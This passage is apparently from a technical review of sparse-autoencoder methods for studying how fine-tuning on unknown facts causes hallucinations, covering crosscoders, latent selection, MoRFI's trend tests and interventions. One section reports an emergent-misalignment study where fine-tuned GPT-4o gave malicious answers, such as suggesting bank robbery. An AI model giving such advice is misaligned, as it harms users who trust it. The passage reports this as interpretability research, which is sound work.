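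They excluded extremely long activations, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. These made up less than 1% of activations and came mostly from newlines and the special token that opens every text. They also warn that the usual percentage score has an unrealistic baseline. The Mistral chat model's loss (prediction error) was 1.70 with its real activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero, so an SAE that raised the loss by 0.1 would still score about 99%.

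A later study initially seems to be evidence against transfer. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed its activations from before and after through the same frozen SAE, which was trained on the instruction-tuned model. After 2,000 examples of a task about logical relations between sentences, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to those from before fine-tuning, but the SAE's latent activations had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

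Chopra concludes that the meaning changes greatly even though the activations stay stable, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Activations often share a large common component, and this SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding, which may remove much of it. Suppose every activation is a common vector of length 3 plus a token-specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. If fine-tuning turns only the token-specific part, to a cosine of 0.6 with its old direction, the cosine between the whole vectors is $(9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96$. Both layer 22 figures could then describe the same change. The encoder's thresholds widen the gap further, because a small shift can switch a latent on or off.

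Latent activations can therefore have low similarity even when reconstruction is good, though Chopra did not report reconstruction quality. Low similarity may even be a good sign, since a dictionary whose activations didn't reflect the changes would be useless for finding their effects. The size of the drift is more of a concern. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 11% after training on invented names, compared with 4% at layer 22 here. The models and layers differ, but the fact that SAEs have transferred to chat models isn't enough reason to assume that one will transfer in a study of newly learned facts.

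### Checking reconstruction after fine-tuning

The basic check is to run the SAE on the same questions in the base model and in each fine-tuned model, and to compare the share of variance it fails to explain:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

The sums run over token positions $t$, and $\bar{h}$ is the model's average activation. If the share rises from the base model to the known-only model, the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately because of the new format or other effects of training. If it is higher still in the unknown-only model, training on unknown facts has changed the activations in ways the SAE captures less well. It also helps to compare the number of active latents per token, which can rise while the error stays low, as it did in Mistral.

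Researchers should test an SAE on the study's own questions, because how well it reconstructs activations can depend on the text. Kissane and colleagues found that both the base SAE and the chat SAE reconstructed activations less well on about 50 instructions and the chat model's responses than on ordinary text.

An average can hide the part that matters most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean activations of the known-only and unknown-only models are 2.03 apart at the middle layer, according to Dimakopoulos and colleagues, and their steering figures imply that a typical activation has a length of about 11. The squared ratio is about 0.03. An SAE that missed this entire shift would add only about 3% of the squared activation length to its error, which is easy to overlook. It is more informative to test the difference directly. With $\Delta_t$ for the difference between the two models' activations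 at a token and $\hat{\Delta}_t$ for the difference between their reconstructions, the captured share is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert \Delta_t - \hat{\Delta}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2}.$$

The latents describe nearly all of the difference between the two models if the value is near 1, but if it is near 0, most of the difference is in the error, where no search over latents will find it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report neither figure. Their successful interventions show that base-model dictionaries contain some useful directions, but don't measure how much of the change these dictionaries miss.

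### Retraining the SAE

If the check fails, the experimenter can continue training the base SAE on the fine-tuned model. Kissane and colleagues did this for the Mistral chat model with 5 million tokens. The adapted SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, used fewer latents, and handled the extreme activations. Adapting an SAE to each of 42 checkpoints with 5 million tokens would take 210 million tokens in total, about a quarter of the number used to train the one from scratch.

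An adapted SAE can represent new directions but doesn't identify which ones are new. Its existing latents may also have changed during adaptation, so a difference in latent 10007 between two checkpoints could come from the model or from the SAE. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the adapted latents were as interpretable as those of the SAE trained from scratch.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning from both models at once. It reads their activations at the same layer and token, and gives each latent a single activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions:

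$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

If only the fine-tuned model uses a property, the latent's direction for the base model should shrink to zero. Comparing the lengths of the latent's directions for the base and fine-tuned models should then show what fine-tuning added.

Minder and colleagues found that this comparison is unreliable in the original crosscoder design, which gives each latent a penalty of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert)$. Suppose both models represent a property with directions of length 1 and the activation is 2. A shared latent has a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. A base-only latent and a separate fine-tuned-only latent have a combined penalty of $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, so the penalty doesn't favor the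 shared one. The crosscoder can therefore make an old property look new. It can also shrink the base direction to zero when the property is only weaker in the base model.

Both errors occurred in a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The original design labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them also helped explain the base model's activations. The BatchTopK variant did much better. It keeps only the most active latents in each batch, so representing a property twice uses up two of the limited places.

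They then added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked the BatchTopK latents by how chat-specific their directions were. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the less chat-specific half closed 6%. In the original design, the less chat-specific half did slightly better.

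Even the improved crosscoder left out a lot. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a direction that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in different situations. This distinction matters for hallucinations because a misused old direction would suggest a different fault from a new one.

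Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions is much narrower than chat training, so its traces may be harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten models deliberately given narrow changes in behaviour. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent whose role was confirmed both by steering and by the texts that activated it most. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five of the ten, depending on how many latents they allowed. The paper's own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the base and fine-tuned models, succeeded on all ten.

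Limited text is another obstacle. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chat conversations to train each crosscoder. The 10,461 development questions in *MoRFI* would supply about 260,000 pairs, assuming perhaps 25 tokens per question. A crosscoder for this problem would have to learn mostly from other text, on which the known-only and unknown-only models may hardly differ.

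### Layer, token positions and scaling

Dimakopoulos and colleagues read activations only at the middle layer of each model, which is layer 20 of 42 in Gemma. They chose it because earlier research had found that models recall facts around there. Reading one layer keeps the search manageable, but it would miss a fault that arises in later layers. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. Reading a later layer also has a drawback, since Chopra's results suggest that the latent activations there may have moved further from those the SAE was trained on.

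A question produces one activation vector per token, so the experimenter also has to choose which tokens to use. Dimakopoulos and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over every token except the first. Leaving out the first token removes the main source of extreme activations. Newlines were the other large source in Mistral 7B, and the prompts contain line breaks, so some extreme activations may remain.

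Averaging over tokens favours latents that are weakly active everywhere over latents that are strongly active in one place. In a 25-token text, a latent with an activation of 10 on the place name alone averages 0.4. A latent at 0.5 on every token averages 0.5, so it appears more active, though it may respond only to the format. Many tokens in these texts are fixed markers and instructions. These may still matter, since 40% of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found in the Gemma chat model were active mainly on such markers. All the *MoRFI* models learned the same format, so comparing them removes much of its effect. Still, a study of how a model looks up places might do better to use only the last token of the place name, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they measured drift.

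*MoRFI* averages activations over sample text in which the expected answer follows the question, and the averages include the answer's tokens. Every checkpoint reads the same text, so differences between checkpoints come from the models. But these activations are recorded while the model reads the correct answer, whereas the error under study occurs when the model produces a wrong one.

Latents also can't be ranked reliably by activation if their decoder directions differ in length. A latent with an activation of 2 and a direction of length 3 moves the vector by 6, while one with an activation of 5 and a direction of length 1 moves it by only 5. Dimakopoulos and colleagues rescaled every direction to length 1 and scaled the encoder by the original lengths, which leaves each latent's contribution unchanged. Each activation then equals the distance the latent moves the vector, and steering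 at a given strength moves the vector equally far for every latent.

### Split, absorbed and unstable latents

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well and still split them poorly into latents. Chanin and colleagues found one such problem, absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its role. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer about Milan, and absorption keeps a "European city" latent from activating there. Ablating that latent won't change the answer, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the error had nothing to do with Milan being a European city.

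Splitting spreads what seems to be one concept over many latents. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed splitting in GPT-2 Small and reproduced it in toy models. Their test sentences mention two people and repeat one name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For comparison, they built a reference dictionary from the known contents of the sentences. Its entry for a name in a given role was the average activation over sentences with that name in that role, minus the average over all sentences. Some SAEs trained on these sentences were about as effective as the reference dictionary for editing the model's internal representation of the names. SAEs trained on general web text also had interpretable latents for the task.

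If an SAE split a habit of unsupported answering into separate latents by topic, ablating one latent would correct only answers on that topic, and the effect could be too small to notice. Steering is less affected by this splitting because it applies the latent's direction whether or not the latent is active. Splitting may also make fragments of one direction look like separate findings. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.3 among their best latents and describe it as generally low, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Some of these latents could therefore be overlapping fragments of a broader direction, although SAE directions may overlap more than random ones even without splitting.

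Dictionary size also affects the findings. Chopra nudged activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them and looked up the labels of the latents that switched on or off most often. After training on tool use, 42.5% of these latents in the smallest dictionary at layer 22 had labels unrelated to any assistant skill, compared with 12% in the largest. These percentages are based on only 40 and 50 latents, and the logic task showed no such trend. Even so, a claim that fine-tuning damages unrelated knowledge should hold in more than one dictionary size.

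Two SAEs trained with different random seeds can also learn different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests whether attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly latents influence one another, carry over between such runs. It rewrites one SAE's vectors in terms of the other's and scores how much of the original graph this reproduces, with 1 for a perfect copy. The score was 0.246 when a single vector replaced each original and 0.568 when up to 32 did, so much of the graph was specific to one run.

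A steering direction is less fragile than a graph because it is a fixed vector that has the same effect on the model whichever SAE it came from. The SAE's seed could still change which latents rank highest, how many of them work for steering, and what labels they get. Repeating the search with a second SAE would show which of these findings are stable.

### Random networks and curved features

Labels are the least reliable part of the evidence. Dimakopoulos and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that SAEs recover structure even from untrained networks. An untrained network stores no facts, so a label such as "locations and cities" can reflect patterns in the text alone, even if the latent plays no part in recalling places.

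Engels and colleagues, whose study supplied the Mistral SAE, also found features that need more than one dimension, which SAEs can miss. Suppose a model represents a property by position on a circle, and fine-tuning rotates the circle by 90 degrees. A fact at $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0, 1)$ and needs a correction of $(1, -1)$, while a fact at $(-1, 0)$ moves to $(0, -1)$ and needs the opposite correction, $(-1, 1)$. Adding a fixed vector that corrects one of them doubles the error of the other. Steering with single latents would therefore show little or no average gain, even though the damage is a simple rotation.

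### Latents as candidate directions

Dimakopoulos and colleagues answer these objections by treating each latent only as a candidate direction. They keep a latent only if its activation follows the share of unknown facts and steering with it improves accuracy more than steering with control latents does. Under this approach, a latent doesn't need to match a real feature, have a sensible label or reappear with another seed.

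Testing latents by intervention is a good defence against false discoveries, since a meaningless latent should fail the test. This is also why an imperfect dictionary is still worth using. Random guessing would rarely come close to a useful direction, because even the best of 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.06 with any particular target. An SAE at least provides directions along which the model's activations vary.

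The defence does not cover directions missing from the dictionary. Even if every latent fails, the cause may still be a direction that fine-tuning created, a feature split across several latents, or a rotation that no single vector can reverse. The defence also does not support explanations based on the latents' labels. If steering with a "locations" latent restores country answers, the experimenter has evidence about the vector's effect but needs further tests to show that the model uses the vector to represent locations.

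## Selecting candidate latents

Steering tests a latent directly, but it is slow. Testing all 32,768 Llama latents in both directions on the 10,461 development questions in *MoRFI* would require generating about 686 million answers. Experimenters therefore rank the latents by a score that is faster to compute and steer only those near the top. It makes sense to keep the list fairly long, even if this wastes some computing time on useless latents, because a useful latent left off the list never gets tested.

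Some scores compare a latent's activation between models or between questions. Others estimate what the latent does to the model's output.

### Differences between two models

The simplest score is the change in a latent's average activation over a fixed set of prompts $E$:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\left(z_k^{\text{after}}(x) - z_k^{\text{before}}(x)\right).$$

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this score to study another side effect of fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow field such as car maintenance, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

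They ran an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out such answers. They averaged the change in each latent's activation over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most. Then they steered the original model with each of these latents at the same strength. For the most effective ones, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and ended up with ten latents. Adding these directions made the original model malicious, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

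The latent with the strongest effect, "toxic persona", ranked tenth of 2.1 million by increase in activation. Other scores also order latents poorly near the top. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several selection methods and finds that steering doesn't keep improving as more top-ranked latents are added. Replacing the lower half of a list with random picks from around the cut-off sometimes improved the results. An experimenter who tests only the top ten latents could easily miss the best one.

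For hallucinations, the natural models to compare are the known-only and unknown-only models, because both learned the same answer format. Wang and colleagues looked only for latents whose activation increased. A hallucination study should also keep latents whose activation decreased, since fine-tuning may have weakened a direction the model needs to recall facts.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to four models. Only 7–27% of the latents changed, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. A short list of candidates is therefore realistic, but large changes are often uninteresting. Most of the latents that changed responded to the structure of the prompt in early layers and to the structure of the output in later layers. Latents related in meaning to the behaviour stood out most clearly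 in the middle layers.

Comparing two models also can't separate the effect of the training data from random differences between the two training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same facts in a different order would produce slightly different activations. This was a smaller problem in Wang and colleagues' study because the same latents came up in all nine models.

### Differences between correct and wrong answers

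A second approach uses a single model and scores each latent by its average activation on wrongly answered questions minus its average on correctly answered ones. The weights are the same for every question, so differences between training runs don't affect the score, but the score can still reflect differences between the two sets of questions.

For example, suppose a latent has activation 1 on every question about where someone went to school and 0 on all other questions. If school questions make up 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, the latent's score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But its activation is the same for right and wrong answers to school questions, so the score only reflects that school questions are a difficult topic for the model.

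Comparing answers within each relation would remove this error, but obscure schools would still differ from famous ones. A better design again uses two models. The experimenter takes the questions that the known-only model gets right and the unknown-only model gets wrong, and checks whether a latent differs more between the models on these than on questions that both get right. Comparing the models on the same question controls for its topic and difficulty. Random differences between the training runs can again affect the result, although a difference that shifted a latent equally on all questions would cancel out.

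With thousands of questions, there is enough data to control statistical errors properly. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a method based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but no link of their own to the outcome. A latent stays on the list only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. This limits the expected share of false discoveries, meaning latents associated with the outcome only by chance. The school latent could still pass, since its association with wrong answers is real.

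### Attribution to the answer

A latent that causes an error must at some point make the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, estimate this from the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token. For a latent with activation $s_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, they compute

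$$C_i = s_i\, d_i^{\top}\left(W_U[\text{wrong}] - W_U[\text{correct}]\right).$$

In the Milan example, the wrong token is "Greece" and the correct one is "Italy". If the latent has an activation of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the column for "Greece" and 0.1 with the column for "Italy", then $C_i = 2 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.8$. The latent raises the logit of "Greece" relative to that of "Italy" by 0.8.

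They applied this to Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of 131,072 latents. To find the layers where hallucinated answers diverge from factual ones, they measured each answer's squared distance in latent space from the average factual answer. The gap between the two groups grew about twentyfold from layer 23 to layer 35 of 42. Within these layers, they selected the 100 latents with the largest average $C_i$ and trained a simple classifier on their activations to recognise hallucinated answers.

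The classifier's AUC, the probability that it gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random factual one, was 0.93 with the selected latents and 0.76 with 100 random latents from the same layers. On questions from another dataset, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.68. Scoring latents only by their effect on the wrong token gave 0.88 on the original data, so including the correct token helps.

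Chen and colleagues describe the selected latents as responsible for the errors, but a good classifier is weak evidence for this because it can use any latent that accompanies errors. Even classifiers using random latents did much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answers would test the claim more directly.

Some of the latents are also very specific. The examples that most strongly activated one latent in layer 27 were all ones where the model wrongly answered "1993". On average, the latent was 23 times as active on hallucinated answers as on factual ones. Suppressing it might correct some dates, but would do little to restore facts about countries and schools.

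The formula also covers only the direct path from the latent to the output. A latent in the middle of the model could cause later layers to retrieve the wrong country without directly favouring any country's name. Its $C_i$ would be close to zero, even though removing it might correct the answer.

### Effects on output tokens

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate latents that detect something in the input from latents that control the output. For each latent they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score is the share of the tokens with the latent's highest activations that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplify the latent. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions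 and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the amplification minus $P$ without it.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Mild steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Another latent, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. About 60% of latents had output scores below 0.01. When these were discarded and the model was steered with the remaining latents, the intended words appeared about 0.4 times more per text, from a starting point of 0.5 to 0.6. Discarding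 the same number of latents at random made no significant difference.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, get a similar score without running the model. They multiply each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and check whether the ten tokens the direction promotes most belong together, based on their spelling, their embeddings, and how sharply the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models pass, with the lowest share in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half in the last.

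They checked this by ablation, pairing latents that passed with latents from the same layer that didn't. In 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the latent that passed had the larger effect on the associated token's logit. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for latents that passed and at most 0.13 for the others. So the weights alone can identify latents that strongly affect the logits of particular tokens.

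These scores are useful for steering a model to write about a topic such as hair. They are less suited to finding latents that restore lost facts, because the most useful latents would change how the model retrieves facts, while the word it produces would still depend on the question. Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in the middle layers, where Dimakopoulos and colleagues read their activations, so filtering by output score could remove the latents that restore facts. Liu and Deng measured how strongly each decoder direction affects the next layer's attention and found the greatest effect in the middle of the model. This suggests one way such latents might work, since a latent there could change which earlier tokens the model draws on without promoting any particular word.

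### The MoRFI algorithm

Dimakopoulos and colleagues use all seven mixtures. Their Algorithm 1 looks for latents that change steadily as the share of unknown facts rises.

The selection method takes a table with four dimensions: six training lengths, seven mixtures, all the latents and all the development questions. For Llama, the table holds about 14.4 billion numbers. Each number is one latent's activation in one checkpoint, averaged over the tokens of one question and its expected answer. The user chooses one dimension to look for a trend along and another to average over. The main analysis looks for trends across the mixtures and averages over the training lengths. Swapping the two selects latents whose activation changes with the length of training.

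The algorithm first draws 10,461 questions at random with replacement, so some questions appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It repeats this 1,000 times. Each resample uses the same questions for every checkpoint to keep the comparison fair. The algorithm averages each latent over the drawn questions and then over the six training lengths, which gives seven numbers per latent in each resample, one for each mixture.

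Two tests then check these seven numbers for a trend. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the values by their ranks and compares them with the order of the mixtures:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a value's rank and its mixture's position and $n$ is 7. The second is the Mann-Kendall test, which takes all 21 pairs of mixtures and subtracts the number of pairs in which the activation falls from the number in which it rises. Both tests ignore how far apart the values are. A latent passes if both give a p-value below 0.05 and agree on the direction.

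Next, the algorithm subtracts each passing latent's value at 0% from its value at 100%. It lists the 1,000 latents with the largest increase and the 1,000 with the largest decrease. If fewer than 1,000 pass in one direction, the published pseudocode would fill the rest of that list with latents that failed, so an implementation has to exclude them.

Finally, it keeps only the latents that appeared in the lists for all 1,000 resamples. This rule is strict, since a latent with an independent 99.9% chance of being included in each resample would have only a 37% chance of being kept. Depending on the model, between 160 and 713 latents remained in each direction, or 0.5–2.2% of the dictionary, which is few enough to steer with one by one.

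The following invented values show how the tests treat two latents:

| Unknown facts | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Latent B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Latent A has the ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7. Only two values are out of place, each by one position, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/336 = 0.96$. Its activation rises in 20 of the 21 pairs, and both tests give p-values below 0.01. Latent B has the ranks 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 7, which gives $\sum d_i^2 = 38$ and $\rho = 0.32$. Its activation rises in 13 pairs and falls in 8, which is close to chance, and it fails both tests.

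The intermediate mixtures show roughly how much a latent varies for reasons other than the share of unknown facts. Latent B changes by about 0.3 between neighbouring mixtures, so its increase of 0.35 between the two extreme models is weak evidence that the share affects it. Ranking by the difference between the extremes would still put latent B first, because latent A increases by only 0.15.

The rule can miss a latent that changes abruptly and then levels off. Suppose a latent's activations are 0.10, 0.41, 0.39, 0.42, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.40 as the share of unknown facts rises. The activation quadruples as soon as the training data contains any unknown facts, then stays roughly level. Its $\rho$ is 0.43, so the latent fails the rule, although unknown facts have clearly affected it. Accuracy in the *MoRFI* runs fell gradually as the share of unknown facts rose, which makes a gradual cause more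 likely, but a latent that changes abruptly could still contribute.

A steady trend doesn't prove that the unknown facts caused the change in a latent. Each unknown fact replaces a known one, so the loss of known facts could have caused it instead.

### Trends that arise by chance

Seven values have 5,040 possible orders. Of these, 152 pass both tests, 76 rising and 76 falling. If fine-tuning on unknown facts had no effect on any latent and every order were equally likely, about 3% of the latents would pass, or roughly 990 of the 32,768 in the Llama dictionary.

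With seven points, requiring both tests is no stricter than requiring the Mann-Kendall test alone. An order passes Mann-Kendall only if at most three of the 21 pairs go against the trend, and every such order also passes the Spearman test.

The number of latents MoRFI kept is not in itself evidence of an effect. About 990 would pass the trend tests by chance, and MoRFI kept 421 for Llama and 1,176 for Gemma, counting both directions. The comparison is rough because the algorithm has further filters and many latents are probably almost never active. Latents also shift together because they all describe the same few models, so the number of chance trends in one experiment could be far above or below 990.

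Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing so many latents. They argue that passing by chance in one resample is not enough, because a latent must pass both tests, appear on the list in every resample, and then improve accuracy when they steer with it.

Resampling shows whether a trend depends on which questions the experimenter used, but not whether it would reappear if the models were trained again. Suppose a latent's activation has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions. Its average over 10,461 questions then varies by only about 0.005 from one resample to the next. If an accident of training makes that average 0.05 higher in the model with 75% unknown facts than in the model with 50%, it will be higher in practically every resample. A chance order of the seven models can therefore appear in all 1,000 resamples.

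Averaging over the six training lengths helps. Each length was a separate run, so if the chance variations were independent, averaging would make them about 2.4 times smaller. Real trends would be clearer and false ones would look smaller. But a latent with no real trend still has its seven averages in some order, and 3% of the possible orders pass, however small the differences are. All six runs for a mixture also used the same training facts, so averaging would not remove the effects of any peculiarities in those facts.

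The steering test, which comes last, is the strongest part of their reply. Most false candidates should fail it, and it requires little more than computing time. If steering along a direction restores answers, the direction affects recall, but it may do so whether or not fine-tuning on unknown facts changed it. The claim that unknown facts shifted the model along this direction still depends on the trend being real.

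With seven mixtures, no latent can pass a Bonferroni correction. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 32,768 latents gives about 0.0000015. The lowest p-value a latent can have is 2/5,040, or about 0.0004, because seven values can be ordered in 5,040 ways and two of those are perfect, one rising and one falling.

Shuffling the mixture labels would be a useful check that takes little compute and no new training. The experimenter assigns the seven percentages to the models in a random order, reruns the whole algorithm and counts the surviving latents, then repeats this for many orders. The original count is convincing if it is far above nearly all the shuffled counts. The 3% figure already gives the expected average number of passes in the trend tests, but the shuffles would also show how widely the final count varies when latents change together.

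Repeating the training runs would be a better check, though it would take more compute. The experimenter would train all seven mixtures again with new random seeds and a new draw of facts, and keep only latents that trend in the same direction each time. With two independent sets of models, the number of latents expected to pass by chance falls from about 990 to 15, and with three it falls below one. At a single training length, three sets would take 21 runs, half of the 42 checkpoints that Dimakopoulos and colleagues produced for each model. Each set would be noisier than an average over six lengths, so this check would miss more of the weaker trends.

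### Predicting interventions from activations

Even a trend that reappears in every set of runs only describes activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine how much any score of this kind can reveal about an intervention. They define a latent's attribution as the first-order effect of the intervention. If $H$ is the activation vector, $F(H)$ the log-probability of the answer and $\Delta(H)$ the change the experimenter makes, the attribution is

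$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how much the output changes for a small movement in each direction. Computing it for a given prompt takes one backward pass through the model, the computation normally used in training.

An example from Guo and colleagues shows why activations alone aren't enough. Suppose the vector has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. We can't tell from the activations and outputs alone which entry matters, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on their own, the recorded data can't determine the size of the effect or even its sign without further assumptions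 about the model. This result applies to correlations, differences in class means and rank tests.

In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied, partly because they compared at most eleven similar prompts at a time. Eleven prompts can cover at most ten dimensions out of thousands. A study with 10,461 questions would cover far more dimensions, but two latents that almost always rise and fall together would still be hard to tell apart.

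Guo and colleagues tested four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and birthplaces. For single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit between activation and output did so in 17–35%. The linear fit did worse than chance partly because they counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The fit also used only the last token of the prompt, and some latents that affected the output were active only on earlier tokens.

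The difference also affected which latents an experimenter would choose. In 16 of the 28 groups of prompts, the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect. The latent ranked first by their main activation-based score had the largest steering effect in 3 groups, and the latent with the largest fitted coefficient did in 1. In a single example that they chose afterwards, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first by activation hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

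The proof concerns one fixed model, so it doesn't formally apply to trends across seven fine-tuned ones. But MoRFI's selection step also uses only activations, not the model's answers, so it provides no information about the effects of steering. Guo and colleagues still consider activation-based scores useful for finding candidates, as long as claims about an intervention are based on evidence from that intervention.

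The two kinds of score would work well together. An experimenter could take the latents that MoRFI keeps and rank them by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, using questions that the unknown-only model gets wrong. One backward pass per question covers every latent in the dictionary, so the ranking would need at most 10,461 passes. By comparison, steering with each of the 421 Llama candidates in both directions requires generating about 8.8 million answers.

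A gradient only describes small changes, though. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it still predicted the effect well for steps as large as a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Dimakopoulos and colleagues first steer with each candidate at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector, which may be too large a step for the gradient to predict. A latent with a small gradient could still restore answers at that strength, so it is safer to use the gradient to decide which candidates to test first than to rule any out.

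## Testing a candidate latent by intervention

The main ways to test a candidate latent are zero-ablation, mean-ablation, steering and restoration. Each moves the residual stream vector along the latent's direction by a different amount. They test different things, so a latent can pass one and fail another.

The earlier two-dimensional example illustrates all four. The activation vector is $h = (3, 1)$, and the latent has direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and activation $z = 2$. The SAE reconstructs the vector as $(2.7, 1.6)$, which leaves an error of $(0.3, -0.6)$.

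### Four interventions

Zero-ablation subtracts what the latent contributed:

$$h' = h - z\,d = (3, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, -0.6).$$

Removing the latent's contribution from the vector tests whether the latent's activity contributes to the answer. The rest of the vector, including the reconstruction error, stays in place. Setting the activation to zero inside the SAE and using the new reconstruction, $(1.5, 0)$, would lose the error. Adding the error back gives $(1.8, -0.6)$ again.

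Ablation reduces the vector's dot product with $d$ from 2.6 to 0.6. The remaining 0.6 is the sum of 0.9 from the other latent's contribution, $(1.5, 0)$, which points partly along $d$, and −0.3 from the error, which points slightly against it. Zero-ablation does nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, so it can't test whether reactivating a latent that fine-tuning silenced would help. For a latent that is active on almost every token, zero is an unusual value, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

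Mean-ablation avoids unusual values by replacing the activation with a fixed reference $r$, usually the latent's average over a set of prompts:

$$h' = h + (r - z)\,d.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the example vector becomes $(2.1, -0.2)$. This tests whether the answer depends on the latent's value for this particular question. Makelov and colleagues use averages over prompts from the same task because these keep what the prompts share, such as grammar, and remove what is specific to each one. But if fine-tuning raised the latent on every question, the average keeps that increase too. For example, if the latent's average in the damaged model is 1.9, mean-ablation moves the vector by only 0.1 and the error stays. Taking the average from the known-only model would solve this.

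Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + c\,\alpha\,s\,d.$$

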